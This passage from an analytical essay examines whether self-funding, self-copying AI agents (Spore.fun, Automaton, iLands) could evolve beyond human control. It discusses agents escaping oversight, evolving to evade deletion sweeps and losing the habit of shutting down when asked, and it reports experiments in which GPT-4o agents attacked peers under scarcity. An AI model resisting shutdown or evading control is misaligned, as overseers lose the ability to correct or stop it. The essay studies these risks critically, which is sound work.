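| Own resources | Access to an environment, including cloud computing | No obtaining cloud computing autonomously |
| Own copying | Replicating or creating instances autonomously | No deploying itself without supervision |
| Heritable variation | Lasting prompts, memories or code, and a way of varying them | Records of each system's lineage |
| Weak deletion | None | Revocable variants and shutdown tests |
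| Many generations | None | None |

Selection pressure is missing from the left-hand column. It isn't a separate condition in the growth model, because selection follows whenever heritable differences affect copying or removal. Rana and Singh count benchmarks, markets and survival as sources of selection, so finding that a system is under selection doesn't show whether its fitness is imposed or implicit.

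As a result, the assessment could flag systems that are far from independent. A coding agent might start helper agents, save notes for later versions, rewrite its instructions, compete for users and browse the web. It would arguably have all five properties, yet it would stop as soon as its owner closed the account. Assessors could distinguish this agent from one that could survive alone by asking who pays for the copies and how quickly someone could remove them.

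Rana and Singh want measurable thresholds, but most of their limits are prohibitions that a system either obeys or breaks. In a sealed-off environment, developers could estimate quantities from the growth model, such as an agent's daily surplus, the cost of a copy and the average time before removal. They could then calculate the expected number of copies per lifetime. A developer might treat an agent that makes 0.9 copies very differently from one that makes 0.01, although neither could yet sustain a population.

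Such estimates would be reliable only if agents behaved in the test as they do elsewhere. Rana and Singh ask for shutdown tests under both familiar and changed conditions. Some of Cicala and colleagues' programs, for example, needed only a single number to distinguish a test from an opportunity to copy themselves.

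## Agents that earn money or obtain their own compute

Dogariu and Pouwelse simulated servers that paid for their own copies with simulated income. Since late 2024, developers have released agents on the open internet that are supposed to earn real money, and some are also supposed to pay for offspring. Müller and colleagues point out that AI agents have already copied themselves to other machines in laboratory tests. Getting an income and protection from deletion is therefore probably harder than copying.

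### Whose profit?

An agent that earns money does not necessarily multiply. Suppose a woman runs an agent that does paid translation, and she keeps what it earns. She may spend the money on running more agents or on a car. The number of copies depends on her decision, so she is a breeder. Revenue is tied to replication only if the agent holds the money and pays for copies itself, because then anything that raises its income can also raise the number of copies.

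Qu and colleagues describe three ways to divide the money once an agent has offspring. Each copy can have its own wallet and keep everything it earns. All the copies can share one wallet with the developer, who can stop them reproducing by taking the money out. Or each copy can keep a private wallet and pay part of its surplus to the developer, like a tax. Qu and colleagues expect the shared and taxed versions to appear first, because both bring the developer money.

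A tax also slows copying. Take the earlier example of an agent with a surplus of $10 a day, a cost of $200 per copy and an average life of 30 days. If the owner takes a fraction t of the surplus, the expected number of copies per lifetime is

(1 − t) × 10 × 30 / 200 = 1.5 × (1 − t)

This falls below one if the owner takes more than a third, so a greedy owner could keep a population from sustaining itself without thinking about safety.

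Many agents that handle money have none of their own. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026), a survey of agents sold as cryptocurrency investors, found that most do not trade autonomously. Giza, one of the projects it lists, had 30,000 agents managing $6.9 million from users' wallets in November 2025, or about $230 each. A good return might persuade a user to deposit more, but the user would still make that decision.

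### Spore.fun

Artificial-life researchers considered self-supporting programs before language models were good enough to try supporting themselves. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes programs meant to live for themselves rather than serve as tools. They ran in 2022 on a test network, where the currency has no real value.

Spore.fun used real money. Marvin Tong and the Phala Network, which provides secure computing hardware, launched it on 25 December 2024. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, studied it by reading 17,214 posts from the original agent, tracing transactions on the blockchain and interviewing core developers. Its agents were language-model programs with a memory, and their life cycle had four steps:

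1. A new agent issues its own meme coin, a cryptocurrency that people buy mainly to speculate, and promotes it on the social network X.
2. Trading in the coin pays for the agent's computing.
3. If the total value of the coin reaches $500,000, the agent may reproduce. It creates a wallet for the child and passes on its "genome", a list of settings such as how often to post, with random changes.
4. If the coin misses that target within a set time, such as 14 days, the agent shuts itself down and any money left goes into a common treasury.

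Phala claims that the agents evolve without human intervention and that profitability determines which survive, much as in natural selection. The original agent had two children, Adam and Eve, and the next three generations had six, four and one members. By 18 May 2025 all thirteen descendants were dead and only the original was still running, with $114,072 in its wallet. Solana Compass' *Spore* (2026) reports that the original last posted on X on 24 January 2026 and that its coin has lost more than 99 per cent of its peak value, although nobody has announced a shutdown.

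The starting money came from people who bought the coins. They had reason to be optimistic, because an earlier agent called Terminal of Truths had obtained $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, and its coin had briefly been worth $1 billion. But people buy meme coins for the chance to resell them at a higher price, so an agent that depends on their money runs out of income when people lose interest.

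Reproduction therefore depended heavily on luck. Hu and Rong found that public excitement could matter more to a young agent's prospects than anything in its code. They also report that Adam and Eve had identical genomes and that every agent used the same language model. If siblings hardly differ and hype determines which of them reproduce, heritable traits are only weakly linked to reproduction, and selection can have little effect.

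Adam and Eve came to behave differently because each kept a memory of its own conversations on X. Adam posted that its children should have no features for interacting with humans, while Eve welcomed suggestions from the community. Hu and Rong caution that these posts were outputs of a language model with different memories, not signs of intent. Tong then decided to make the difference heritable by writing separate rules for the two lines. Adam's descendants were to launch coins quickly and without protection, and Eve's were to accept "DNA" proposed by people.

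Memory also gave outsiders a way in. Some users repeated an insult until the agent began using it.

Other outsiders, traders and bots known as snipers, preyed on the agents by watching the wallets that pay for new coins and buying up a child agent's coin the moment it appeared. This left little for anyone else. The developers first spread the money over seven trial launches and kept the one that snipers had affected least. After legitimate buyers complained, the developers switched to a launch in several stages, in which any coin with suspicious early sales was abandoned.

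Hu and Rong compare the contest to the arms races in Tierra. But Tierra's programs evolved resistance to parasites by mutation, whereas here the developers wrote the defences. Hu and Rong themselves ask whether agents that need this much protection are evolving in the wild or in a terrarium.

Spore.fun's developers gave up some control. The private keys to each agent's wallet stayed inside sealed hardware that even the server's owner could not read, so nobody else could spend the money directly. But the developers could still patch the agents' code and had a switch that could terminate any of them. Spore.fun gave its agents much more control over their money than over their reproduction.

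### Automaton

In February 2026 the developer Sigil Wen attracted attention with Conway Research's *Automaton*, an open-source agent that he advertised as the first AI able to earn its own existence, replicate and evolve without a human. It is meant to pay for its own servers and to stop running if it can't.

When someone starts an Automaton, the software creates a cryptocurrency wallet and begins following an instruction that person wrote. As the balance falls, the agent switches to a cheaper language model and drops inessential tasks. It stops when the balance reaches zero. A successful agent is supposed to rent a new virtual machine for a child agent, put money into the child's wallet, write its first instruction and leave it to run.

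An Automaton's profit is strictly its own, because parent and child each have a wallet and can spend what they earn on copies. Heritable variation could be extensive, because an Automaton can edit its own source code and write new skills. It isn't supposed to change its three laws, which every child receives. The first forbids harming people, even to survive, and the second requires honest work that others pay for voluntarily. Conway Research protects the files that contain these laws, which preserves the wording but doesn't ensure that the model obeys them.

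People keep a good deal of control here as well. The creator can top up an agent's balance with a single command and has the right to audit every change it makes to itself. Automatons also run on Conway's cloud service, and whoever owns the machines can turn them off. Wen announced that he had bought more machines for the service. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls it a misconception that a wallet makes an agent autonomous, because a wallet only removes the need for a person to approve each payment.

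The promoters' figures provide little information about earnings. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) reports that thousands of agents were already running in February and spent $1,000 of server credits within minutes. Conway Research says its software tracks lineages, but gives no count of descendants.

A public registry doesn't fill the gap. Each Automaton is meant to register on a blockchain under the ERC-8004 standard, which many other projects also use. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 386,665 registered identities in August. But *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) classed 49.5 per cent of the registrations it examined as empty and another 47.0 per cent as mass-produced from templates and inactive. It judged only 0.9 per cent to be genuine agents. If that proportion held for all 386,665 identities, about 3,500 would be genuine agents.

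The most detailed record of a single run is the programmer vmxd's post *An AI Agent Spent $39 and Earned $0. The Engineering Was Real*. It doesn't name the software, but it repeats Automaton's slogan. A user ran the agent for 14 days. It completed 276 goals, spent $39.26 on its language model and earned nothing. Many of the goals were to write sales documents that no customer had requested, including at least 265 batches of proposals. vmxd thought the code was good, but concluded that the pressure to survive produces busywork when there is nobody to sell to.

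One run is too little evidence to judge thousands of agents, and another Automaton may make money. But selection could not easily fix this agent's failure, because an agent that never earns anything leaves no offspring that could do better.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, also criticised the project. According to ForkLog, he objected that it lengthened the "feedback distance" between humans and AIs and that, for now, it produced low-quality output instead of solving people's problems. In the terms used here, he was defending imposed fitness. A person who pays an agent's bills regularly has to decide whether the agent is worth keeping.

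Bankless' *web 4 cost of autonomy* observes that Automaton is designed around the goal of survival rather than completing tasks. This makes Automaton harder to use as evidence about evolution. If an Automaton tries to stay solvent, it does so because its developer built it to, so selection for survival isn't needed to explain its behaviour.

### Agents looking for work

Other projects have left fuller accounts of what agents earn, though none of these accounts describes offspring.

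In September 2026, people began receiving emails from AI agents asking for paid work to cover their running costs. The agents came from a platform called iLands. Its founder, Kaixin Tang, described its finances in a statement reproduced by Smith (2026). The platform had more than 27,000 agents. Each started with 3,000 to 10,000 platform tokens, which represent computing costs at roughly 1,000 tokens to the dollar, and spent about 230 a day. Only 173 agents had run out of tokens.

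The survival rate is less impressive than it looks, because an agent spending 23 cents a day could last between 13 and 43 days on its starting balance without earning anything, and some of the agents were very young. One that wrote to the philosopher Henry Shevlin gave its age as about 12 days. Tang also said the company was covering much of the cost. An agent that runs out of money isn't permanently removed from the population either, because it enters a "Deep Rest" from which it can recover.

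Some of these agents found customers. In *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'*, Bronsdon (2026) describes hiring one out of curiosity after seeing Shevlin's post. At the platform's rate, $8 would run an average agent for about 35 days if it received the whole sum. But the novelty of being asked for work by an AI will wear off, and customers like Bronsdon may be paying for the story as much as for the writing. If iLands agents paid for copies of themselves, the ones that wrote the most touching emails might multiply whether or not they were good at anything else.

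Two accounts of an experiment involving an agent known as Sami differ substantially. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* says that a Japanese research project gave six agents $600 each and no further instructions, and that five ran out of money while Sami survived by freelancing.

In *79 days 2370 spent 50 earned*, the blogger samiopenlife, who writes as an AI agent and is apparently Sami, reports spending $2,370 and earning $50 in 79 days. The agent had a budget of $30 a day, so its earnings would have covered less than two days, and somebody seems to have kept funding it. Two publishing sites banned or suspended its accounts, a marketplace for agents rejected every bid it made, and it earned nothing in the last 39 days.

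build or die's *The Graveyard* lists 66 agents that have stopped running on another platform. They lived on deposits, and when the deposit ran out, the agent wrote an epitaph and went dark. The site marks some as killed by their users, including one that had completed only seven cycles of activity. A list of deaths can't give a survival rate without a count of the agents still running, but it does show that users were deleting agents as well as letting them go broke.

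### How much money is there to earn?

Automaton and other software can use a system called x402 to pay small sums in digital dollars each time they use a service. Enthusiasts often cite the huge number of payments made through x402. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 136.7 million of these payments, worth $44.1 million, made on one blockchain over 280 days.

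The researchers found that 21 per cent of the payments were fictitious, meaning the money moved in a closed loop or from a wallet to itself. Another 64 per cent passed between wallets that appeared to be linked. An intermediary pays the transaction fees, so a company can generate millions of payments at almost no cost to itself. The researchers could trace only $187,861 to an identifiable service from the main catalogue. Their upper limit for independent payments was much higher, at $20.3 million, because they could not identify most of the recipients.

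Of the 624 sellers in the catalogue that had ever received a payment, 249 had earned $10 or more. Conway Research complains that the most intelligent system ever built can't buy a $5 server. The median seller had earned less than that, $3.96 in total. These sellers offer data and services to agents but don't have to be agents, so the figures describe the market an agent would enter, not what agents in it earn.

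Jin and colleagues measured a later 30-day period, in which 84,314 sellers received $639,049, an average of $7.58 each before costs. Some of that money may also have come from linked wallets.

Agents could earn more by doing ordinary freelance work. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a test in which agents attempt real freelance projects such as architectural design and 3D animation. They quote results in which an agent called Manus succeeded at 2.5 per cent of the projects. But the test dates from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. It also measures whether the work is good enough, not whether the agent would make a profit. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues still reported a lack of tests that measured an agent's revenue and costs together.

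An agent's costs may matter as much as its skill. Qu and colleagues mention a developer who reported that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a model that its maker says costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week. An agent with that income and cost would clear $32 a week and could afford a $200 copy after a little over six weeks, but it would lose money if its running costs doubled.

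Qu and colleagues expect agents to become profitable as costs fall, and argue that an agent needs only a narrow niche or an occasional profitable period. That is plausible, but anyone can use the same cheaper, better models to do the same work and keep the profit. This competition should push prices down towards the cost of running the model, which would leave an agent nothing to spend on copies of itself unless it had some advantage that others couldn't rent.

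### Which conditions held

| Case | Own resources | Own copying | Heritable variation | Weak deletion | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spore.fun | Yes, while people bought the coins | Yes, above a threshold set by developers | Little | No, developers had a kill switch | Five |
| Automaton | Intended, but the one detailed record shows no income | Intended | Extensive by design | No, the company owns the servers | No count published |
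| iLands | Partly, with a company subsidy | None reported | None reported | No, the company runs the platform | None reported |
| Sami | No, $50 earned against $2,370 spent | None reported | None reported | No, it depended on a sponsor | None reported |
| Simulated servers | Only with simulated income | Yes | One trait | No, one update reached them all | Several |

Among the real cases, Spore.fun comes closest to implicit fitness, but its fitness was still partly imposed. Its developers set a target of $500,000, and an agent that could pay its expenses but was unpopular had to die. A population in which programs bought copies whenever they could afford them would need no such target. An Automaton needs only enough money for a child, so its design is nearer to implicit fitness, although there is much less evidence that it works.

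The simulated servers model the agent's profit better than either, because each parent server gave its child 40 per cent of the Bitcoin it had left after paying the child's first bill. The parent created the child's wallet and then discarded the key. But a server that was shutting down and could find no running peer sent its money to the human operator, a fallback that Dogariu and Pouwelse plan to remove.

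### Accounts, banks and the law

No row of the table shows weak deletion, partly because of people other than the developers. X limits every account to 2,400 posts a day and requires a verified phone number from accounts that use its developer tools. Since April 2025 it has also banned "inauthentic" accounts and behaviour. The Spore.fun agents found their buyers on X, so a suspension could have cut off their income no matter how securely they held their keys.

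Banks are another obstacle, because they verify customers' identities, and an agent is not a person with one. Cryptocurrency avoids this requirement, and some services now accept it as payment for computing. Conway's cloud, for example, lets an agent rent a server without a human opening an account. Rana and Singh's proposed ban on agents autonomously acquiring cloud computing would apply to such services.

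The law doesn't treat AI software as an independent actor either. Qu and colleagues note that courts look to the people who develop, deploy or operate it. In a 2025 case in Florida, for example, a judge let a claim over a teenager's suicide proceed against the developers of a chatbot. Assigning responsibility this way becomes difficult if an agent has changed its own code, produced offspring and is no longer in contact with whoever launched it. As one remedy, they discuss a limited legal status, like a company's, that would let a court fine an agent or freeze its funds. They warn that developers might use this status to escape blame, so anyone who enables or profits from an agent should stay liable too.

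Some rules already apply to how agents look for work. Smith, who heard from at least six of the iLands agents in two days, complained that they were ignoring CAN-SPAM, the US law on commercial email.

Qu and colleagues argue that central control can make self-funding agents rarer but cannot rule them out, because an agent can spread across several providers and countries. They also think that account suspensions give developers a commercial reason to make agents more independent. This is true of a single determined developer, but rules that only shorten how long agents run or raise the price of a copy can still keep a population from growing, even if nobody can find every agent.

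## Whether selection without human control would favour selfish traits

If those rules failed and a population of agents began to sustain itself, all three camps would expect harm, but they disagree about how much and how soon. Szathmáry warns that evolvable AI could replace or at least dominate humans, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks expects deceptive, power-seeking agents that quickly drift from what their designers intended. Boudry thinks animal-like drives would take millions of rounds of selection to evolve.

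### When selfishness pays

The fear that selection would favour selfish traits comes partly from digital ecologies such as Tierra, where parasites evolved without anyone intending it. A program that copies itself using only its own resources competes with programs that also use the resources of others. If only the number of copies matters and freeloading takes little effort, freeloaders spread. Under the same conditions, programs that can easily avoid deletion also spread.

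In the growth model, h·u drops out once people stop making copies, so a trait no longer loses ground just because it makes an agent less useful to them. It spreads if it adds more to self-copying than to removals (Δs > Δd). Take the earlier agent that clears $10 a day, pays $200 for a copy and lasts 30 days on average. Suppose a variant steals some of its computing and clears $15 a day, but people who notice the theft delete it sooner. The growth rates per day are

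honest agent: 10/200 − 1/30 ≈ 0.017

thief: 15/200 − 1/L

where L is the thief's average life in days. The thief spreads only if it lasts more than about 17 days.

So the inference from Tierra holds only if selfishness is easy and carries little penalty. In Tierra, any program could run its neighbour's code without a penalty. A selfish agent on the internet has to get past passwords and billing systems, and it may lose honest customers if it gets a bad reputation. People would still influence which traits succeed in such a population through what behaviour they punish and how often they notice it.

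Boudry and Friederich expect intelligent AIs to plan their own evolution. They point out that people have weakened natural selection on themselves since the industrial revolution by reducing infant deaths and births. A single system that controlled all its own copying could weaken selection on itself in a similar way. Many independent agents would find such restraint harder to maintain, because agents that planned to make more copies would come to outnumber the others.

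### How large models differ from Tierra's programs

Language models cost far more to run than Tierra's programs, which cost almost nothing. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) paid $10.21 to run twelve agents through ten generations of a simple game with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 9 cents with the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. Agents that paid their own bills would be under pressure to use cheap models, much as equal turns on the processor favoured short programs in Tierra. Cheap models are usually less capable, which would limit the harm each agent could do, at least until cheap models improved.

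An agent can also save money by passing on only its instructions and memory and renting a model from a company. Copying then takes seconds, but the agent depends on the company, as a parasite in Tierra depends on its host, and the company can cut it off. An agent that carries its own open-weight model avoids this dependence but has to find chips that can run the model. Compressed models run on ordinary computers, while the largest need data-centre hardware, which has fewer owners and is easier to monitor.

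The camps' timescales differ so much partly because they assume different generation times. Hendrycks imagines AIs modifying themselves up to thousands of times an hour. At a thousand generations an hour, a million generations would take six weeks. An agent that has to save for 20 days to pay for each copy would need 55 years for a thousand generations and about 55,000 years for a million. The faster figure is a rate of edits, and selection can't act on an edit until it changes how many copies an agent leaves, for instance by winning customers or getting the agent caught. That may take days or weeks, however quickly the agent rewrites itself.

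On the other hand, language models wouldn't have to start from scratch. Tierra's parasites arose by mutation from a program that could only copy itself, whereas a language model has already learned from human writing how people cheat, bargain and help one another. It could also find and borrow useful code. Selection would only have to make an existing behaviour more common, which can take dozens of generations instead of millions. A fixed drive for self-preservation that holds in every situation, which is what Boudry is talking about, is more demanding and may well take longer to evolve, but agents could do a good deal of harm without it.

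### Agents under scarcity

Several experiments have tested what language models do when resources run short. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put agents on a 30-by-30 grid with scattered food. Agents used 2 units of energy to move, 1 to stay put and 150 to produce offspring, and they died if they ran out. They could share energy, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt contained the rules but no goal.

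When only reproduction was possible and food was plentiful, the population grew exponentially over 200 steps. The researchers tried this only with GPT-4o mini, a cheap model, because the growing population would have cost too much with the other models.

In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, and two Gemini 2.5 models attacked in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials. Telling the agent in one added sentence that it was a player in a simulation game cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 17 per cent.

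These percentages probably come from very few trials. All of them are multiples of a sixth, and the published averages fit six trials for each model. If so, GPT-4o would have attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8 per cent of the time. The researchers also conclude that larger models are more aggressive, yet GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which they count among the larger ones, never attacked.

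In another test, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a strip of deadly poison. Three models that always obeyed when the route was safe obeyed only a third of the time when it wasn't, while three others walked into the poison every time. The researchers interpret the refusals as self-preservation, but an agent that dies on the way can't fetch the treasure, so staying back may have been a sensible response to the task.

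The two-agent trials involved no inheritance and no generations, so selection can't explain the attacks. Masumori and Ikegami attribute them to training on human text, which is full of reasoning about survival. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) also compares a model's training data to a genetic memory. In its simulations, attacks made up 9 to 14 per cent of actions when agents competed to stay alive, even under moderate pressure. There were no attacks when every agent survived and competed only for mates. An environment in which agents can die may therefore bring out aggression before selection has had time to act.

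Selfishness doesn't always destroy a population, either. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents prompted to be altruistic or selfish fished a shared lake. Altruists preserved the fish for longer in harsh conditions when the agents followed simple rules. But smaller language models often survived longer when they were selfish, and altruistic models sometimes caught too little and starved.

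### Agents under selection

Vallinder and Hughes did include generations. Their twelve agents each began with 10 units of a resource. In each of twelve rounds, the agents were paired, and the donor in each pair could give some of its units to the other agent, which received twice that amount. All the agents end up richer if they all give, but each gains in the short run by keeping its own units and accepting other agents' gifts. After the last round, the richest half survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the game began again.

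Over ten generations, cooperation rose in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell in all five with GPT-4o. Early generosity seemed to matter, since the first generation gave away at least 50 per cent on average in the three Claude runs where cooperation rose, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two.

Part of this may be selection. More generous agents had the advantage in six generations of the best Claude run, probably because the others had learned to give less to freeloaders. They had the advantage in only two generations of GPT-4o's best run. But Claude's new agents also tended to be more generous than the survivors they had learned from, while GPT-4o's tended to be less generous. This difference between new agents and survivors is the Δz term in the Price equation, and it would change the population even if survival were random. Vallinder and Hughes couldn't rule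 out this effect. The agents also knew that the best half would survive, so they could plan for it.

Pilgrim and colleagues avoided both problems in their simulated markets by hiding the payment rule from the agents and running a control group without selection. Accuracy and answer length changed in both markets, and they could attribute three of these four changes to selection. They could not attribute the increase in length in the market where errors were costly, because answers also grew longer in the control group.

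| Experiment | What agents inherited | What decided survival | Likely source of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masumori and Ikegami, two-agent trials | Nothing | Energy | Training and the prompt |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Written strategies | Wealth after twelve rounds | Training, selection or both |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Prompts | A payment rule | Mostly selection |

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a much longer simulation of 2,000 generations, in which 512 users imitate the choices of those whose AI assistants do well. Under moderate selection, no single type takes over permanently. Because users do the copying, the simulation models how people adopt AI assistants, not how AI systems might spread outside human control. None of these selection experiments repeats Ray's work with Tierra, because in none of them did language-model agents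 make and pay for their own copies.

### Would bred traits survive an escape?

A population of AI systems that escaped human control would start with the traits people had bred into it. A reader of one of Boudry's essays argued that AI could only be feral, never wild, and that feral dogs may be more aggressive than pets but still wag their tails. On this view, AI bred to be docile would stay fairly docile.

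Evidence from biology partly supports the reader's view. In *Getting Back to Nature* (2019), Gering, Incorvaia and colleagues conclude that going feral doesn't simply reverse domestication. In *Feralisation targets different genomic loci to domestication in the chicken* (2016), Johnsson, Gering and colleagues studied feral chickens on Kauai and found that selection had mostly acted on different genes from those that changed during domestication.

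Brain size is another example, since domestication shrinks it in many species. *How domestication, feralization and experience-dependent plasticity affect brain size variation* reports that Australia's feral pigs haven't regained the brain size of wild boar in 200 years. Pohle, Zalewski and colleagues (2023) report in *Domestication effect of reduced brain size is reverted when mink become feral* that feral mink have regained theirs.

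Sociability, the trait that matters most to people, seems to be one of the less durable effects of domestication. *How (and why) languages became more complex as we evolved more prosocial* notes that feral animals keep some features of domestication, while their sociable behaviour in particular tends to reverse. Some of that reversal may come from growing up without people rather than from selection.

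How long a bred trait lasts depends on what it costs. Suppose that 99 per cent of escaped agents are docile and the rest aren't, and that the others leave slightly more copies in each generation:

| Extra copies left by agents that aren't docile | Generations until they are half the population | Time at 20 days per generation | Time at one day per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48 | 2.6 years | 7 weeks |
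| 1% | 462 | 25 years | 15 months |
| 0.1% | 4,597 | 252 years | 13 years |
| None | Never, apart from chance | – | – |

Selection would affect some parts of docility much more than others. Politeness does little to hinder an agent and may help it find customers, so it could last indefinitely. An escaped agent that shut down when asked would not survive, so that habit would probably be among the first to disappear. A population of agents could therefore remain polite long after it had become hard to stop.

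A model's parameters don't decay as genes do, so an agent that copied them exactly would keep its training for as long as it used that model. But an agent that could choose its own model could lose its inherited restraint in one step by switching to one of the "uncensored" versions that people already share.

### Reciprocity and kinship

Evolution has also produced a great deal of cooperation, and Hendrycks considers whether it might protect people. One route is reciprocity, in which an animal helps another that is likely to return the favour, or helps others to earn a good reputation. Vallinder and Hughes give a condition under which helping only those with a good reputation can hold out against simple freeloaders:

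q × b > c

Here c is what the helper gives up, b is what the recipient gains, and q is the chance of knowing the recipient's reputation. In their game b is twice c, so agents would need to know a partner's reputation more than half the time.

Hendrycks accepts that AIs might come to cooperate with one another this way, but he thinks people would benefit only while they had something to offer in return. Humans cooperate with other humans but rarely with ravens, and far more capable AIs would have as little to gain from cooperating with us.

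The other route is kinship. A gene for helping relatives can spread because the relatives may carry it too. The biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule is that such helping spreads if

r × b > c

where r is relatedness. For full siblings r is one half, so the sibling must gain more than twice what the helper loses. For exact copies r is 1, and any help that does more good than it costs will pay. Between an AI and a human it is essentially zero. Hendrycks observes that we are much more closely related to cows than to AIs, and expects kin selection to make AIs favour one another at our expense. Competition between groups wouldn't help either, because groups made up only of AIs would outcompete mixed ones unless people added something of value.

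The kinship argument is the stronger of the two, since nothing people do will make them relatives of an AI. But it predicts how AIs would behave after long selection, and today's models don't yet fit the prediction. In Masumori and Ikegami's trials, both agents apparently ran the same model, so GPT-4o was killing a copy of itself. The reciprocity argument depends on how long escaped agents would need people to generate electricity, make chips and buy their services. That could be a long time, and until then people would have something to bargain with.

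Hendrycks puts more hope in incentives, in building AIs with something like a conscience, and in cooperators banding together to stop bullies. Boudry's idea that docile AIs would hunt down feral ones resembles the last of these.

### Antibiotics and arms races

Müller and colleagues think hunting down agents could make the problem worse, because any control that isn't completely effective would select for agents that evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

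Suppose there are 10,000 escaped agents, of which 100 are good at hiding. A sweep deletes 99 per cent of the ordinary agents and 20 per cent of the hiders, which leaves 99 ordinary agents and 80 hiders. The survivors then double in number, and a second sweep at the same rates leaves two ordinary agents and 128 hiders. The first sweep removed 98 per cent of the population and the second removed 64 per cent. People who counted only the agents they could find might think that almost none were left.

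The comparison explains why resistance would spread, but control can work without being perfect. In this example, a sweep that caught more than half of the hiders would make their numbers fall too. Doctors slow the evolution of resistance by giving several drugs at once, and defenders could also combine methods. If one agent in 10,000 can evade each of two unrelated methods, only about one in 100 million can evade both. Agents that can redesign themselves might find ways to evade control faster than bacteria do, so combining methods helps most while the population is small.

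Boudry accepts that feral AIs would be very hard to stamp out, and that each attempt would favour the hardier ones. He expects an arms race that neither side wins for good. His closest comparison is with computer viruses, some of which alter their own code to avoid detection. Defenders have always caught up before a virus infected every computer, and decades of this contest have produced no truly catastrophic outcome. He thinks feral AI could threaten humanity's existence only if one system improved itself so fast that nobody had time to respond.

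The history of computer viruses is reassuring about defence, since intelligent people have attacked computers throughout it without winning for good. It is weaker evidence about evolution, because people write most new viruses, and even a virus that alters its own code usually does so in a way its author designed. Defenders have also been about as clever as attackers so far. Boudry's docile AIs would need to keep up with the feral ones, though they would have far more computing power.

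Boudry adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely eat all their prey. He allows one exception, our ancestors, who drove several large animals to extinction. He thinks feral AIs would be in a weaker position than our ancestors were, because they would face capable domesticated AIs instead of large, slow-witted animals.

Parasites often spare their hosts because a parasite that kills its host too soon loses its chance to spread. Escaped agents would also depend on people, as long as people ran the power stations and chip factories. But that dependence would favour restraint only if reckless agents suffered more than the others. An agent that ruined its only customer would bear the loss itself. But if thousands of agents each did a little damage to the power grid, careful agents would lose as much as reckless ones, so selection would not protect the grid.
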